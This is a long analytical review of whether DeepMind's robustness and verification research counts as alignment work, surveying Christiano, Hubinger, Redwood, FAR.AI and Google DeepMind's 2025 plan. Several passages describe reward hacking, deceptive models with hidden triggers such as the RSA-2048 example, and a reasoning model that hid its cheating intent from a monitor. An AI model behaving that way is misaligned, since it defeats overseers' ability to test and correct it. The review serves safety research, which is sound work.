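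A year later, Leike and colleagues included the group's methods in their plan for training agents on a reward learned from user feedback. The plan can fail if the reward model misrepresents what the user wants, or if the agent does not do what a good reward model would reward.

They call the latter problem the reward-result gap. They define it as the difference between the reward model and the reward function the agent seems to be maximising, supposing an observer could work out that function perfectly from the agent's behaviour. They write that an agent with a correct reward model may still behave in an unaligned way, and that one possible cause is an input crafted by an adversary. Under this definition, an agent that fails on an adversarial example can count as misaligned even if its designers gave it the right objective.

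The plan lists five challenges and ten approaches to them. Adversarial training is one of the ten, and Leike and colleagues assign it to three challenges:

- reward hacking;
- unacceptable outcomes, which are too costly to allow even in training;
- the reward-result gap.

In reward hacking, the agent itself can be the attacker. It may discover observations that the reward model wrongly scores highly, just as an altered picture can fool a classifier. The agent has less freedom than someone who edits pixels, because it has to produce those observations by acting in its environment. But it doesn't need hostile intent, since ordinary training already pushes it towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

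Leike and colleagues propose training agents to look for such weaknesses. A user would review the failures and add them to the feedback the reward model learns from. They cite *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, which was then anonymous and under review, for this search. They warn that the method might need too much data to be practical.

An attack of this kind would test whether the objective itself is right, which would count as alignment research under almost any definition. But it was a proposal, and the group's own attacks were on image classifiers and on agents whose task was already fixed.

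Leike and colleagues also imagined establishing trust in a trained agent through safety certificates, evidence meant to convince an outsider, such as a score on a secret set of tests or a proof that a computer can check. They cited Dvijotham and colleagues, and a paper by Eric Wong and others, for verification of networks with more than a million parameters, and concluded that verifying reinforcement-learning agents of a practical size might soon be possible. They hoped to check properties such as how an agent treats its off-switch and whether it causes side effects.

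They cite *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* as a way to make such proofs easier. They also suggest correcting a learned specification with new feedback while training continues, so that the model doesn't learn to exploit loopholes in it.

The plan therefore draws on four of the group's papers, and Kohli and Uesato are among the 38 people thanked in it for detailed feedback, so the two teams clearly knew each other's work. But the citations show how Leike and colleagues hoped to use the group's results, which may not be why the group produced them. Leike and colleagues also wanted to convince readers that the obstacles to their plan were concrete technical problems, and citing a neighbouring team's progress helped them do so.

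Their closing remarks treat robustness and alignment as separate subjects. They write that research on the robustness of computer vision is essential for dealing with adversarial inputs, and that alignment research could similarly remove future obstacles to using machine learning in complex settings. The comparison would make little sense if they already regarded robustness in vision as alignment research. They seem to have seen it as a related field that supplied tools.

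### A workshop for near-term and long-term safety

The maze paper's venue does not clearly show what the paper was for. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop dealt with both current safety problems and ones that more advanced systems might make worse, such as cleverer ways of exploiting a badly specified objective. Krakovna, one of the organisers, wrote that a main goal was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety.

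Most of the accepted papers addressed near-term problems. Krakovna counted 5 of the 35 as work on long-term safety or value alignment. Another 14 were about adversarial examples and 2 about verification. The maze paper was not among the five, although Avraham Ruderman gave one of the workshop's talks on robustness. A place on the programme therefore shows that the organisers considered a paper safety research, but not necessarily alignment research.

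One of the five was similar to the maze paper. Zac Kenton and others had studied how well agents avoid catastrophes in new gridworlds after training in only a few. Both papers are about whether an agent that does well in familiar surroundings will fail in new ones, even without an attacker. Krakovna doesn't explain why only Kenton's paper counted as long-term work. Kenton's team also tested a remedy, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, which may have made the connection to advanced agents easier to see.

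The workshop's panels discussed how far the two kinds of research overlap. According to Krakovna, they raised the idea that robustness can contribute to value alignment, because an agent that games its reward is in effect finding adversarial examples for the reward function. They also warned that similar problems may need different solutions, since a method that works on today's systems may not be general enough to help with value alignment.

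## How alignment and security researchers judged the work

Researchers outside DeepMind disagreed about whether this kind of work was alignment research. Paul Christiano gave some of the best arguments for both sides in an essay he published on 1 February 2018, the same month that Uesato and colleagues released their paper on weak attacks.

### Why aligned AI might need worst-case guarantees

Christiano argued that if a powerful AI system can cause irreversible harm quickly, good average behaviour on the training data isn't enough, because a single failure on a rare or unfamiliar input could cause that harm. Developers would need to know that the system never fails too badly. Christiano thought this might be impossible, and he counted it among the most likely reasons why "prosaic" alignment, which means aligning systems built with existing kinds of machine learning, might not work.

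In a separate discussion with critics, he explained why retraining doesn't remove the problem. When conditions change, a model usually gets worse until its developers retrain it on the new data, so the total loss stays limited. But the model might fail by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. A system that makes a million decisions a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake on each, has an excellent record if a mistake wastes an hour of somebody's time. But if any mistake would end all further correction, there is a 63% chance of that happening on the first day.

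The researcher Daniel Ziegler treated rare catastrophes as a large part of the alignment problem. In a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, he split alignment into two parts, a division he credited to Christiano. One is oversight, which is difficult because people often can't tell whether a system's action was good and so can't train it properly. The other is keeping catastrophes to a minimum.

Christiano saw three routes to worst-case guarantees: adversarial training, verification and transparency (looking inside a model to see what it is "thinking"). He wanted alignment researchers to prioritise them. DeepMind's group worked on the first two, so by this argument much of its programme was alignment research, regardless of how the group introduced it in its papers.

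Christiano's endorsement had limits. He described himself as an outsider to all three fields, and his examples of verification came from other groups because DeepMind's verification papers weren't out yet. He was recommending a problem and some ways to attack it. He also saw how adversarial training could fall short. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, the 25th takes a little over a year and the 35th about a thousand years, so a thousand times as much computing would find only ten more failures. Some of the failures that developers never reached will then occur in the world, which is far more complex than any training procedure.

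### Malign and benign failures

The same essay contains the main argument against calling the group's work alignment research. Christiano distinguishes benign failures, which are mistakes, from malign ones, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal. A system that fails benignly may behave erratically or do what an outside attacker wants.

Benign failures can still be disastrous when the stakes are high, just as human incompetence can. Christiano compared them to physical or computer security vulnerabilities, which create openings for conflict but don't steadily push the world towards outcomes people would reject. He was mainly interested in malign failures, which do push the world that way. He thought they were less likely than benign failures and that developers might be able to avoid them even in the worst case. He considered it unnecessary, and probably impossible, to avoid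 benign failures in the worst case.

Nearly every failure that the DeepMind group found is benign in this sense. A classifier that labels a sloth "race car" isn't pursuing a goal, and neither is a simulated body that falls over. The classifier's mistake is benign even if an attacker prepared the picture, because Christiano's definition includes failures that serve an attacker. So the group put most of its effort into failures that Christiano was willing to accept.

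Rohin Shah expressed a similar priority in a 2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter. He thought an AI system was extremely unlikely to take an irreversible catastrophic action by accident, and was much more worried about a system "adversarially optimizing against us". He was commenting on delegative reinforcement learning, a theoretical method by Vanessa Kosoy in which an agent hands some decisions to an advisor who knows how to avoid states that do permanent damage. The same issue discussed Kohli's interview, but Shah's remark wasn't about Kohli's work. Still, the objection applies at least as well to research on crashes and falls.

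Kosoy replied that most intentional catastrophes are also accidents from a suitable point of view. An agent that hacks its own reward channel appears to act against its designers on purpose, but it can also be described as not knowing which states corrupt the reward. In her other example, one of the agent's hypotheses about the world behaves like an agent itself. This hypothesis predicts correctly for a long time, then deliberately makes a false prediction to steer the agent into disaster. The agent that trusted it fails out of ignorance. Kosoy argued that an agent that consults its advisor when it is unsure would be safe in both cases.

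Shah wasn't persuaded. He argued that an agent that wanted to make paperclips might build a complicated gadget without the advisor realising it was a self-replicating robot. Kosoy answered that the agent would have to justify its plans in terms that the advisor could have come up with, though she conceded that this wasn't a sufficient defence against manipulation.

If Kosoy is right, the boundary between the two kinds of failure depends partly on how one describes the system, and research on mistakes is closer to alignment research. Her remedy also requires an agent to detect when it is unsure, so that it can ask for help. Ordinary networks lack this ability, and the one that misclassified an image as a race car was more than 99% confident.

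### Do the methods carry over to malign failures?

A method developed on benign failures might still work on malign ones. A sound verification bound holds for every input in the set, whether a failure there would have been benign or malign. A model can't invalidate a correct proof by behaving well only when it is observed. As already described, though, verifiers can't handle large models, and nobody has a specification of "no malign behaviour".

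Attacks carry over less well. Suppose a model behaves properly unless its input contains one particular string of 20 letters, out of about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings. A search that follows the gradient can't tell which letters to change, because the model behaves equally well on all the wrong strings. SPSA, the gradient-free attack, does no better. The error measured under attack is zero, and nearly all of the model's worst-case loss is obscurity in Uesato and colleagues' sense. They wanted developers to avoid models whose failures are hard to find, but this model was presumably not built with that advice in mind.

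A model might even develop such behaviour without anyone planning it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the concern that a model could learn what its trainers reward and begin to appear aligned, to keep training from changing its real objective. Such a model would have a reason to behave well on any input that looked like a test. An ordinary image classifier has no such reason, so an attack's success against classifiers is weak evidence that it would work on such a model.

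The failure predictor tends to miss failures that need abilities an agent's earlier versions lacked, and malign failures need competence.

Christiano thought transparency had a special advantage against malign failures. He argued that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, makes a model intelligent only in the parts that it exercises during training. A malign failure uses the model's intelligence, so it has to rely on parts that also run on the training data, although under different conditions. Researchers could therefore look for it in the model's ordinary operation, without first finding the input that triggers it. He admitted that the discussion was subtle and easy to get wrong.

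He illustrated this with aliens who use human evolution to train mathematicians. The aliens might test people for generations and conclude that humans always solve the problems set for them. If they could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that people worked only because they expected to die otherwise and would stop at the first opportunity.

The DeepMind group computed bounds on the values inside a network but didn't try to interpret them. It worked on two of Christiano's three routes and left out interpretation, the one he considered best suited to the failures he cared about most.

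Christiano's argument also gives a reason for optimism. A safe model only has to stay far away from catastrophe, whereas an image classifier has to draw the line between cats and dogs in exactly the right place. Christiano hoped that leaving such a wide margin would not make the intended task much harder. If so, the poor accuracy of verified networks may be a bad guide to the prospects for alignment, because requiring the right label everywhere in the box, as the group did, is more difficult. One critic doubted that catastrophes could be separated from the rest of a system's work in this way. If people use an AI to help prevent a nuclear war, many slightly bad decisions that all err in the same direction could add up to a catastrophe, even if none of them looks catastrophic on its own.

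### When a benign error becomes a malign one

Christiano himself pointed out that the two kinds of failure can overlap. In his example, a model of people's preferences is slightly wrong by accident. A search for the highest-scoring strategy will tend to exploit the error, as in reward hacking, and the system then works competently towards something people don't want.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues more generally that most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on helper models, such as reward models, to train or check it. If the main system can exploit errors in a helper, the plan fails, even if it seemed sensible.

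The risk depends on whether the main system has both the ability and an incentive to exploit the helper. FAR.AI rates the risk as high for learned reward models and for schemes in which AI helps people supervise AI, because the main system learns to raise the score the helper gives it. It is lower for systems that only imitate people and for tools that inspect a finished system without training it. Even in these cases some pressure to exploit the helper remains, for instance if developers use an inspection tool to decide which training runs to abandon.

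When a reward model misjudges an input, the failure is benign by itself, but an agent trained on that model may turn it into a malign one. Making the reward model robust would then be alignment work in the full sense. This is the best reply to the charge that robustness research deals with the wrong failures.

It matters which model becomes robust, though. FAR.AI's researchers worry most about helper models, such as reward models, and say that an aligned main system with exploitable weaknesses would not necessarily be dangerous. The DeepMind group mostly tested models that did a task directly, such as labelling a picture or driving a car. Its methods could in principle protect a reward model, as Leike and colleagues had proposed, but making a digit classifier robust does not make a reward model safer.

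FAR.AI did not conclude that safety researchers should do more work on robustness. A problem can be central to alignment and still be a poor choice for additional alignment researchers, and machine-learning researchers had already given robustness a great deal of attention, with modest results. FAR.AI's subjective guesses in 2023 were a 20% chance of solving it before transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly) and a 35% chance that nobody ever solves it. Its researchers were more enthusiastic about alignment methods that would tolerate vulnerable models, which few people were studying.

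### How outsiders classified the papers

People who compile lists of safety research have to decide case by case what counts. In 2020 Riedel and Deibel published a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, partly to help donors compare organisations. It aimed at near-complete coverage of formal papers from DeepMind and 16 other organisations between 2016 and 2020, about 360 items.

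Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if it was directly motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI go well and contributed something of substance to it. The paper didn't have to mention transformative AI, because some researchers work in places where that would seem odd. But Riedel and Deibel excluded anything that people would probably have written without such concerns. They wanted to keep out "every paper on, e.g., adversarial examples", a subject they took to be motivated by capabilities and near-term safety. They also generally left out work on self-driving cars, but they named robustness and verification among the topics that count as technical safety.

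The database nevertheless contained a good deal of DeepMind's robustness research. A commenter named Jacob objected to this. He was evidently Jacob Steinhardt, since he mentioned his own verification work with Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang, which Dvijotham and colleagues had compared with their own method. He noted that the list covered DeepMind's papers on adversarial robustness fairly comprehensively but ignored most such work from elsewhere. It included a Dan Hendrycks paper with DeepMind co-authors, but not another from the same year that had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. It also left out the verification papers by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's group. Steinhardt argued that if those didn't belong, about half of the DeepMind papers didn't either, because they were on almost identical topics and some were follow-ups to Wong's.

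Riedel agreed and said most of them would go. Riedel added the missing papers for now but expected a later review to remove them as too near-term.

The figure of one half is one critic's estimate, and nothing else in the exchange comes closer to a count. The database's compilers asked safety organisations for lists of their output and searched review articles, so they could find a paper with a DeepMind affiliation much more easily than a similar one from a university. A DeepMind paper's presence in the database is therefore weak evidence that anyone had judged it to be alignment research.

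Steinhardt and Riedel then argued about the database's inclusion rule. Steinhardt thought that if MIRI, an institute devoted to long-term AI safety, had worked on verification and academics had ignored it, the database would have included its papers. Other researchers had instead written early verification papers that started a productive field. This seemed strictly better to him, yet he thought the rule penalised them for it. Riedel replied that the hypothetical MIRI papers shouldn't have qualified either. They might have been included by mistake because MIRI would have spelled out the connection to transformative AI, and Riedel, who claimed no expertise in the field, would have found that connection easier to see, or might have been misled by it.

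Riedel also explained that "motivated" meant a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI, regardless of an author's private intentions. Steinhardt disagreed with this forecast about usefulness, citing Christiano's interest in verification as one reason to expect more from it.

The annual literature reviews by Larks, which the Alignment Newsletter recommended to anyone thinking of donating, apply a similar test. In the 2018 review, Larks considered two strategies reasonable: making present-day systems safer in the hope that the methods would generalise, and working directly on problems that only superintelligent AI would raise. Larks didn't know how to weigh one against the other, but saw no need to support work on self-driving cars unless it bore directly on AGI, because companies already had every incentive to solve that problem. The same objection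 could apply to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, which used a car company as its motivating example.

Reviewers also disagreed about a study by Zac Kenton and others on avoiding catastrophes in new gridworlds. Krakovna had counted it as long-term safety work. Larks tagged it "ML_safety" in the 2019 review and couldn't see how it addressed the danger of new environments, because the hazard in the tests was the same lava as in training.

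Lists sorted by problem are more likely to include the group's work. Shah's *AI alignment 2018 2019 review* has a heading for robustness and calls adversarial examples the classic case of its failure. The newsletter issue that summarised Riedel and Deibel's database also filed adversarial examples under technical AI alignment. Yet in that issue Shah described the alignment problem as preventing an AI from adversarially optimising against its user, which no image classifier does. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* instead defines safety research, as work to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions in real conditions with minimal side effects. Those conditions may include malicious inputs, so all of the group's work qualifies, as does a great deal of ordinary engineering.

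### The objection from security

The work may not fit security much better than it fits alignment. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and several colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, a pioneer of research on adversarial examples, argued that papers on defences mostly studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security concern. Real attackers seldom have to keep every pixel within a small distance of its original value.

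Someone trying to get a banned photograph past a filter needs it to stay recognisable to viewers, but can still crop it, tilt it or add a bright border. FAR.AI's researchers, citing Gilmer and colleagues, list rotated images, patches added to a scene and ordinary pictures chosen because the model gets them wrong as inputs that can fool a model.

The last of these can make a verified network easier to attack. Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network for a radius of 8/255 misclassified about half of all unaltered images. An attacker for whom any mistake will do, and who can try one unaltered image after another, would need about two attempts against it and about six against the ordinary network.

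Defenders of work on small perturbations can answer that resisting them is a minimum requirement for security. An attacker who can make any change can also make small ones, so a network that fails against small changes is not secure. This justifies using small perturbations to refute a defence, but not the hope that gradually enlarging the set of allowed changes will lead to security. According to FAR.AI, researchers have found trade-offs between resisting small pixel changes and resisting spatial changes such as rotation.

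The objection concerns defences for image classifiers, so it doesn't apply to some of the group's work. The group never claimed that its search for crashes and falls modelled an attacker. In the image papers, the box was a convenient set of inputs for which the right answer was known. Researchers need such a set to develop proof methods, whether or not a real attacker would stay within it. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't justify it as security work.

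### Robustness and the charge of safetywashing

In a 2024 study of safety research in general, Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and others compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with the models' general capability. Scores on many of the tests closely tracked capability. A company could therefore present gains in general capability as progress on safety, which the researchers called safetywashing.

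Kohli gave some grounds for this suspicion in 2019 when he said that machine learning and the robustness problem were not different from each other. If they were the same, a separate robustness group would have had little to add, but the experiments suggest they are different problems. The most accurate network in Gowal and colleagues' ImageNet test was the one that failed on every attacked picture, and adversaries could beat KataGo despite its superhuman strength.

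General progress helps robustness to some extent. Larger networks and more data improve it, and FAR.AI notes that training a classifier on other data first does too. But these gains mostly add to those from training aimed at robustness, and don't replace that training. FAR.AI suspects that the most capable systems at any given time may be especially vulnerable, because making a system more robust reduces its accuracy.

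The group's main measures were therefore unlikely to improve just because models became more capable, which counts in their favour as safety measures. But this doesn't make them measures of alignment, because a test can be quite independent of general capability and still not measure whether a system pursues the right goal.

### What expert judgement can settle

The experts disagreed more about how to classify the papers than about the papers themselves. Riedel and Deibel's rule, for example, would probably exclude the paper on interval bound propagation, because Wong and Kolter and others were already training networks on provable bounds, and somebody would soon have tried intervals on a larger scale. ETO's definition clearly includes it. Christiano's essay places it on one of the routes to aligned AI, but under his distinction between kinds of failure, its misread digits are the less important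 kind. If it is classified by use, the answer depends on whether anyone later applied the method to a reward model or some other part of an alignment scheme, which nobody could have known in 2018.

The researchers were answering different questions, so no survey of experts could combine their judgments into one answer. Steinhardt and Riedel disputed the rule, but they agreed that DeepMind's robustness papers and the corresponding university work should get the same label because they deal with nearly the same problems. Calling Gowal's bounds alignment research and Wong's bounds machine learning would classify the work by employer.

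## Later use: what safety research took from these methods

Alignment researchers now use automated attacks to find failures in their own models and train on those failures, and a few work on proofs. Some of this work may come from the DeepMind group, but much of it may only look similar, because adversarial training and verification also reached alignment researchers by other routes. The resemblance suggests that this kind of method is relevant to alignment, but only citations or shared authors can show that the group's own papers contributed.

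### Relaxed adversarial training

Adversarial training can only correct the failures that an attack finds. In 2019, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considered how to deal with the failures that attacks miss. Evan Hubinger wrote it while working at OpenAI, with guidance from Paul Christiano. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a model which plans or searches pursues the objective its training rewarded.

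Following Christiano, Hubinger required only that a model always behave acceptably, which allows it to make honest mistakes or do nothing interesting. A classifier that mistakes a sloth for a race car meets this standard, so Hubinger was concerned with a kind of failure that the DeepMind group rarely studied.

The simplest case he considered is a model that misbehaves at random. Suppose it behaves acceptably on m inputs in training and then meets n more of the same kind after deployment. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable action after deployment is

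n / (m + n + 1).

After a million good results in training, the chance of at least one bad result is about 1% over the next 10,000 inputs and about 50% over the next million. Good behaviour in training is therefore reassuring only if the system will handle far fewer inputs afterwards than it did in training, which is hard to arrange.

A deceptive model is a harder case, because it checks its input for signs that training is over. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Nobody had published the factors when Hubinger wrote, but anyone who saw them could check them by multiplication. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors will pass every test, since no attacker can write that input. The factors may still appear in its input after somebody publishes them.

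Christiano's remedy was to make the adversary's job easier. The adversary no longer has to produce the input, only a description of it, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger then estimated the chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment as the largest value, over all descriptions α, of

P(an input fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given such an input).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the factors appear and a 90% chance that the model misbehaves if they do. The chance of both is 9%, although an ordinary attack would have found no failures. Nobody can measure the second probability by running the model, so an overseer would have to estimate it by examining how the model works inside, and a deceptive model might be able to mislead the overseer.

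In 2024, Stephen Casper and others turned part of this idea into a working method called latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to a network's internal activations instead of its input. Shah and colleagues include it in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan. They suggest that an artificial activation could represent the belief that the factors have appeared, even though nobody can supply the factors. They also warn that an activation might represent the belief that the developer wants the harmful action, in which case training against it would make little sense.

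Like latent adversarial training, IBP considers internal values that no permitted input can produce. But IBP covers every value in its intervals, so a good result is a proof, whereas latent adversarial training tries only some changes and can't prove that there are no failures. Hubinger credits the framework to Christiano, whom Uesato and colleagues had also cited and thanked. The two lines of work therefore have a common source, and the similarity probably doesn't come from one borrowing from the other.

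### Language models that test language models

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind automated the search for failures of language models. One model writes questions, the model under test answers them, and a classifier picks out the bad answers. The researchers found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters.

The set-up resembles the group's simulator searches, with the classifier in place of the crash detector. The classifier is less reliable than a simulator's record of a car hitting a wall, so unless people also check the answers, the search misses any failures that the classifier mislabels.

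Shah and colleagues cite this work as a simple way to find inputs for training. This is a clear case of DeepMind's alignment researchers using a DeepMind testing method, but the method didn't come from Kohli's group. None of the paper's nine authors is among the seven group members listed in the March 2019 post.

### Redwood's high-reliability experiment

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested adversarial training explicitly as an alignment method. They chose a harmless task with the same structure as the problem of ensuring that a powerful future system never does anything catastrophic. Their system was given three sentences of a story and had to add another in which no one was injured, with an injury standing in for a catastrophe.

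A language model proposed continuations, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected those that seemed to contain an injury. The researchers set the classifier to reject more than half of all proposals. The filtering hardly affected quality, since raters preferred unfiltered text about 51% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Contractors then tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss. Some used a tool that helped them reword a passage until the classifier missed it. A program also produced paraphrases of known failures. The researchers retrained the classifier on several thousand of these examples.

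On ordinary stories, the filter worked very well even before this retraining. About 2.5% of the original continuations contained an injury, compared with an estimated 0.003% of those that the first classifier let through. Adversarial training lowered the estimate to 0.002%. The test set had 100,000 examples, so the difference amounts to one failure and may well be due to chance.

Retraining brought a clearer but modest improvement under attack. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes to find one in the retrained classifier. More encouragingly, later classifiers correctly handled most of the examples aimed at earlier ones, while earlier classifiers failed on most of those aimed at later ones. Retraining therefore seems to have fixed weaknesses without creating many new ones.

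The researchers also reported that finding each failure cost roughly $8 with their tool, compared with $10,000 through random testing. Most of that saving came from deliberately looking for failures. In a follow-up comparison, contractors who were already doing so worked only twice as fast with the tool as without it. Uesato and colleagues had made a fairer comparison in 2018 by testing their failure predictor against both random starts and a simple rerun of old failures.

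Redwood's researchers later wrote that their first account had been too positive, given their somewhat weak results. One of them said he had hoped for more, though he thought a few thousand examples were not many for a network of that size. Doubling the time an attacker needs, from 13 minutes to 26, is far too little for a system in which any failure would be catastrophic.

The experiment was intended as alignment research, but its failures were benign in Christiano's sense, because the classifier made mistakes and did not try to conceal them. Like the DeepMind group's attacks on image classifiers, the results therefore provide little evidence about whether the method would work on a deceptive model.

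### From rare catastrophes to jailbreaks

Since then, filters and adversarial testing have become common protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with something harmful that it would otherwise refuse. In 2025 Anthropic published a method that, like Redwood's, puts classifiers around a language model, and tested it with thousands of hours of attacks. Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said in a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin that the company started trying to stop jailbreaks only when its models became capable enough for misuse to be a serious problem.

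This use is mainly security, since a person is trying to make the model do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) also separate misuse from misalignment in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They argue that an AGI that does what people want could help some of them cause a catastrophe, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this danger. To reduce it, they recommend robustness, along with control techniques and good governance. On their account, a system needs robustness in addition to alignment.

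Redwood moved on to AI control, which aims to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Researchers measure how useful a system is under normal conditions and how safe it is if the model is working against them. These measures resemble Uesato and colleagues' distinction between expected and worst-case risk, except that the worst case now concerns the model's intentions instead of its input. Shah said this work was probably the outside research that had helped Google DeepMind most.

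### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The most ambitious recent proposal for verification is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others published in 2024. It would combine a world model that describes how a system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that must prove the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right.

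The DeepMind group's proofs had the same parts on a smaller scale. The box around a picture served as the world model, the inequality about labels was the specification, and IBP or a linear relaxation was the verifier. But the box is trivial to write down, while a world model for an agent that runs a laboratory would have to cover chemistry, biology and the people who work there.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, criticised such plans in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it included among safety methods, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it.

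One of his objections is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. That was still true of whole language models in 2026. He adds that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real system. That is too strong, since rounding can invalidate only proofs with a small margin.

His more fundamental objection is that using a world model only replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend that effort on asking directly what could go wrong. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. Biologists don't know what all the DNA in the human body does, so nobody could write the world model for that proof.

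One possible answer is to make the world model cautious, so that it allows more outcomes than will occur, just as IBP's intervals contain outputs that a network can't produce. A proof then holds as long as what happens is among the outcomes the model allows. This helps when people can put limits on what they don't know, as they might for a robot arm. It helps little in the DNA case, where they don't know what they have left out.

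The other answer is to check a system's actions instead of its weights. Shah and colleagues describe such a check, which they call a shield, for an AI that controlled data centre cooling. The shield verified that each action was safe before it took effect. This method requires no proof about the network, but it does require a clear statement of which actions are safe. Engineers have one for cooling equipment but not for most of what a general assistant does.

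### Proofs about code that an AI writes

Verification has made its most visible recent progress on ordinary software. Language models can now write machine-checkable proofs about programs, and Anthropic argued in October 2026 that this makes formal verification feasible on a much larger scale. Such proofs used to take experts years; verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

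These proofs are about the code, not the network that wrote them. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on whether a careful engineer or a deceptive model wrote the proof. That makes such proofs attractive for safety, because people can use work from a model they don't trust. But a proof about one program doesn't rule out that the same model may behave badly in its next task.

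Verifying software also avoids much of the specification problem. A typical proof shows that no input can make a program crash with a memory error. Engineers agree on what a memory error is, but nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful answer. People still have to check which property was proved, since a model could prove one that leaves out what matters.

Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software but says it could not replace work on AI safety. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit programs at the tasks it does best, so people will go on using unverified networks. He also does not think developers can avoid the danger by building only tools, not agents, because anyone can ask a tool which action would be best, carry out the answer automatically, and repeat.

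Kohli often compared his group's work to software engineering, so it has similar aims to proofs about code. But those proofs don't use bounds on a network's outputs, and their methods come from a software tradition much older than the DeepMind group. The rapid progress in such proofs since 2025 is therefore not evidence that IBP or its relatives have become useful for alignment.

### Robustness in Google DeepMind's current plans

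Shah and colleagues' 2025 plan sorts dangers partly by who intends the harm. In misuse the user intends it, in misalignment the AI system does, and in a mistake nobody does. The plan covers misuse and misalignment but not mistakes, because Shah and colleagues think severe harm from mistakes is much less likely. By severe harm they mean something that significantly harms humanity. They say a self-driving car crash wouldn't count, since fatal crashes of ordinary cars happen regularly.

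That excludes most of what the robustness group studied, including the crashes that motivated *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Yet the plan includes several of the same kinds of methods the group used, for other purposes.

| Method | Place in the 2025 plan |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Defence against jailbreaks, and part of training against misalignment |
| Deliberate search for failures | Tests of the defences against misuse and of assumptions about alignment |
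| Proofs about networks | A possible basis for future safety arguments |
| Training on computed bounds | Not among the methods for robust training |
| Failure predictors learned from weaker agents | Not among the methods for robust training |

Adversarial training against misalignment is meant to prevent rare failures, such as a model behaving well only until it sees convincing evidence that training has ended. Another AI system, the judge, helps find informative or dangerous inputs and scores the model's behaviour on them. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They don't know whether such training eventually produces a robust system or just removes one easily found weakness after another, as happened with the Go programs. They also note that image classifiers remain easy to fool after a decade of work and more than 9,000 papers.

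Shah and colleagues' rules for testing defences are close to those that Carlini, Athalye and others wrote for attacks on image classifiers. A red team, which plays the attacker, may get full knowledge of the defences or face weakened ones, because a real attacker might put in more effort. Shah and colleagues also want the red team to be separate from the people who build the defences, so that the two don't share blind spots.

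Google DeepMind's safety reports for new models focus largely on dangerous abilities. The report on Gemini 3, for example, says the model solved 11 of 12 challenges in one test of hacking skill. Here too, a weak test can make a model look safer than it is. Google's security researchers once raised a model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by, among other changes, giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, much as the error measured under attack is a lower bound on the true error.

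Training can also hide a problem from testers, as it does in gradient masking. Shah and colleagues warn that when bad behaviour seems to disappear during training, the model may have learned to behave badly in ways that the judge can't detect. They recommend using different techniques for training and for checking the result. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found such a case at OpenAI. When they penalised a model for stating in its written reasoning that it meant to cheat, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

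Shah and colleagues give proofs about networks a small place in their plan. They say such proofs are feasible only for small networks so far, though proofs about parts of a larger system might be attainable. They count formal methods among the longer-term research worth funding, but for their own plan they favour techniques that developers can add quickly to current training, because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030.

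On technical safety, Shah talked mainly in the 2026 interview about monitoring a model's written reasoning, limiting the permissions of AI agents inside the company, and control. He expected control to provide the main argument, in the medium term, that Gemini won't cause harm through misalignment. He didn't mention proofs about neural networks, though Wiblin chose most of the subjects.

He explained that companies adopt some methods and not others because a model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change made for safety can damage any of the rest. Tests, monitors and extra training data are therefore relatively easy to adopt. Verified training is among the hardest methods to adopt because it changes how the whole network learns and usually reduces accuracy, whereas testers can attack a finished model without altering it. This probably explains much of the difference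 in how widely the two methods were adopted.

### Descent through people, and the limits of use as evidence

The plan's long reference list contains none of the group's robustness papers from 2018 and 2019, but it does contain later work by one member, Jonathan Uesato. He led the papers on weak attacks and on rare failures of agents, then wrote with DeepMind's safety researchers about agents that tamper with their reward, exploit badly written objectives or learn the wrong goal. The list also includes a 2025 study of reward hacking that he wrote with Hubinger and others at Anthropic. Uesato himself is the clearest link between the group and present alignment research. His later work shows that his interests and skills carried over, but it doesn't make his earlier papers alignment research.

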